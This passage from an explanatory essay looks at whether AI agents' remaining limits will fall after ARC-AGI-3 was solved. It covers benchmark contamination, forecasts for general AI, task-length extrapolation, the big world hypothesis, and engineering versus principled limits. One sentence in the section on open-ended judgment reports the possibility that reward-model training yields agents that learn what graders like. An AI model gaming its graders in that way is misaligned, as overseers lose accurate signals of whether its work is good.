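Gary Marcus, who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, sees Astra's shorthand notes as a vindication. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so they can't tell whether OpenAI found a new method or did more of what it was already doing.

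### Will the other limits fall as the benchmarks did?

Three solved benchmarks may not mean that every remaining limit will be overcome in a year or two. One reason is that the training data may have come to resemble the tests. Suppose the public puzzles use 30 basic operations, such as reflecting, counting and filling, and the private puzzles combine the same 30. A model that has practised on thousands of similar combinations could solve private puzzles it has never seen and still be unable to learn a thirty-first operation.

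Gemini 3's unprompted use of the colour codes suggests something of this kind happened with the first two benchmarks. OpenAI also trained o3 on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which the rules allow because those puzzles exist to teach the format. The winner of the 2025 contest relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles. Chollet and colleagues can't say how much such training raised the scores.

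The best check is how well models do on a new kind of test the day it appears, before anyone can practise for it. When ARC-AGI-3 replaced ARC-AGI-2's puzzles with games, the best models scored less than 1%, a month after Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on the puzzles. The test harness deleted the models' reasoning, which partly explains the low scores, but under those conditions skill at the puzzles clearly hadn't carried over to the games.

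Developers then had nearly six months and 25 public games to work with. Astra may have arrived early because models in general improved faster than Chollet expected, or because OpenAI targeted this type of game more than he expected. His original forecast allowed for both. If ARC-AGI-4 has a genuinely different format, existing models' first-day scores on it will be better evidence than Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

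The other objection is that the solved benchmarks cover a biased sample of agents' limits. A good benchmark is short, cheap to run and easy to grade, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks with the same properties. The solved benchmarks don't test the expertise a person acquires in a year at a hospital, or the judgment needed to choose a research question. Even for computer use, agents that did well on the short tasks in the first OSWorld finished few of the long tasks in the second.

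This doesn't justify claiming that a particular limit is permanent. People who made that claim about puzzles of this type had no better evidence than their critics now have for the opposite. ARC Prize (2025) repeats a more careful standard, proposed by Chollet in 2024, that general AI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Each new benchmark tests whether people can still create such tasks. Benchmarks are being solved sooner after their release, which suggests that creating these tasks is becoming harder.

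### Forecasts for general AI

The published forecasts concern general AI and don't ask about world models. Their dates also depend heavily on the definition.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
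| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder set, including a robotics test | October 2032 |

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a survey of the institute's panel in April and May, before Astra's release. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI existed. In another 2026 report, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so the 2050 date may be too late even by its own definition.

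The figures from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, are from July 2026, also before Astra. The weaker of its two definitions requires a single system to pass a Turing test, answer questions that depend on common sense, do well on a school mathematics exam and explore the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with less than 100 hours of play. The stronger one requires the system to pass a longer Turing test and assemble a complicated model car. A language model might meet the other requirements years before it could control a robot well enough to build the car, which could explain much of the four-year difference.

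AI Futures, a forecasting group, extrapolates from the length of the tasks that agents can complete. The research organisation METR measures this as the task length, in a skilled person's working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its task length at 16 hours or more. Growing from 16 to 160 hours, about a month of work, takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings. If the length doubles every 4 months, agents would reach 160 hours in 13 months, in spring 2027. At METR's slower average since 2019, a doubling about every 6.4 months, they would take 21 months, until the end of 2027.

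METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Extrapolating the trend also means assuming that a month-long task is just a longer version of a day-long one. If a month-long task also requires an agent to learn a job while doing it, the trend could slow down without warning.

Dates may also slip for political reasons. Live Science reports that safety concerns led OpenAI to abandon the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra and that AI executives have jointly called for slower research. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation as part of his plan to pace development. If developers slow down, the limits will last longer, but that won't be evidence that they are hard to remove.

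### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024), in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that some of these limits are permanent. They propose that in many problems the world is vastly larger than the agent. The agent can't observe the full state of the world, and even if it could, it couldn't store the right action for every state, so it must rely on approximations.

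The three-room flat has 24 states, so a robot could easily list them all. With 20 more objects, each in any of the three rooms, there are 24 × 3²⁰ states, or about 84 billion. With 200 more objects instead, there are more states than atoms in the observable universe.

General knowledge consists largely of short rules that each cover a huge number of states, such as "shut doors block the way", so an agent doesn't need to list every state. But short rules can't supply many other facts, such as where each object is, which customer dislikes phone calls or how a company's old software handles a missing date. An agent has to store these facts separately or look them up, and it will always have to leave most of them out of its model.

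Faster computers may not remove these limits. Javed and Sutton point out that the world becomes more complicated as computers improve, because it contains other agents that use those computers too. No agent can hold a complete model of a world that includes many other agents as complex as itself.

Some researchers conclude that an agent should keep learning even if the world doesn't change. Suppose a robot can store only one number for how often doors stick. It spends alternate months in two wings of a large building, where doors stick 10% of the time in one and 70% in the other. The best fixed estimate, 40%, is off by 30 percentage points in both wings. If the robot keeps updating its estimate, it will soon get close to the right number each time it changes wings. A larger memory would hold both numbers, but a robot working across a city with a million buildings would have the same problem.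 This is one of Sutton's reasons for objecting to fixed weights, although an agent with fixed weights can get some of the benefit of continued learning by writing notes and reading the right ones at the right time.

People are specialised too, if that means only that they lack expert knowledge of most domains. A surgeon usually can't fly an airliner or draft a tax law, and human societies manage by dividing up the work and writing things down. The criticism of AI agents therefore has to be about how quickly they can become competent in a domain that is new to them.

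The hypothesis also does not imply that AI's range will stay narrow. It sets no particular boundary, and an agent whose knowledge is tiny compared with the world could still know far more than any person. The hypothesis is about typical problems, so it allows for exceptions such as Othello, whose rules are simple enough for an agent to learn completely.

### Engineering, missing ideas and principle

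A limit is probably an engineering problem if a known method reduces it and spending more on that method reduces it further. Narrow training fits this description because adding domains widens an agent's range. The loss of information between steps also fits, because better harnesses have reduced it within months. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level with a harness NVIDIA built. The article doesn't specify which games NVIDIA used or how general the harness is.

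Chollet and colleagues argue that AI can reliably automate a type of task, without any new science, if the model's training covered the relevant knowledge and there is a way to check the results. Even then, people have to collect the knowledge and build the checkers. Automating many tasks currently costs more than it is worth, and Chollet and colleagues expect existing technology to take another five to ten years to spread. So a limit can last for years after researchers know how to remove it.

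For other limits, every known remedy has a serious drawback. Developers can't yet train a model continually on its own work without risking its earlier skills, and notes are a poor substitute for expertise that nobody can put into words. Small networks that predict well often fail to form a coherent model, and the most successful repair, by Liu and colleagues, relied on knowing the form of the answer. The enormous amount of computing Astra needs to learn is probably another of these limits. LeCun and Sutskever have the best case for new ideas here, but nobody can predict when a missing idea will be found. Language models took years to progress from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, and then a single change in training took them most of the way.

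The evidence on open-ended judgment fits neither description well. Reward models let developers train agents on work that no program can check. Better reward models might be enough to overcome this limit, or the training might keep producing agents that have learned what graders like. Kirgis and colleagues' two trials are too few to show which will happen.

Limits of principle apply to every agent. Every learner needs an inductive bias, and an agent can't discover how an unfamiliar environment behaves without information from it. Where chance is involved, one observation isn't enough. If a door opens 70% of the time, an estimate from n attempts has a typical error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), which is 14 percentage points after 10 attempts and 5 after 100. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts. Experience with similar doors improves the first guess, but if this door is unusual, a person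 or a machine has to try it repeatedly to find that out.
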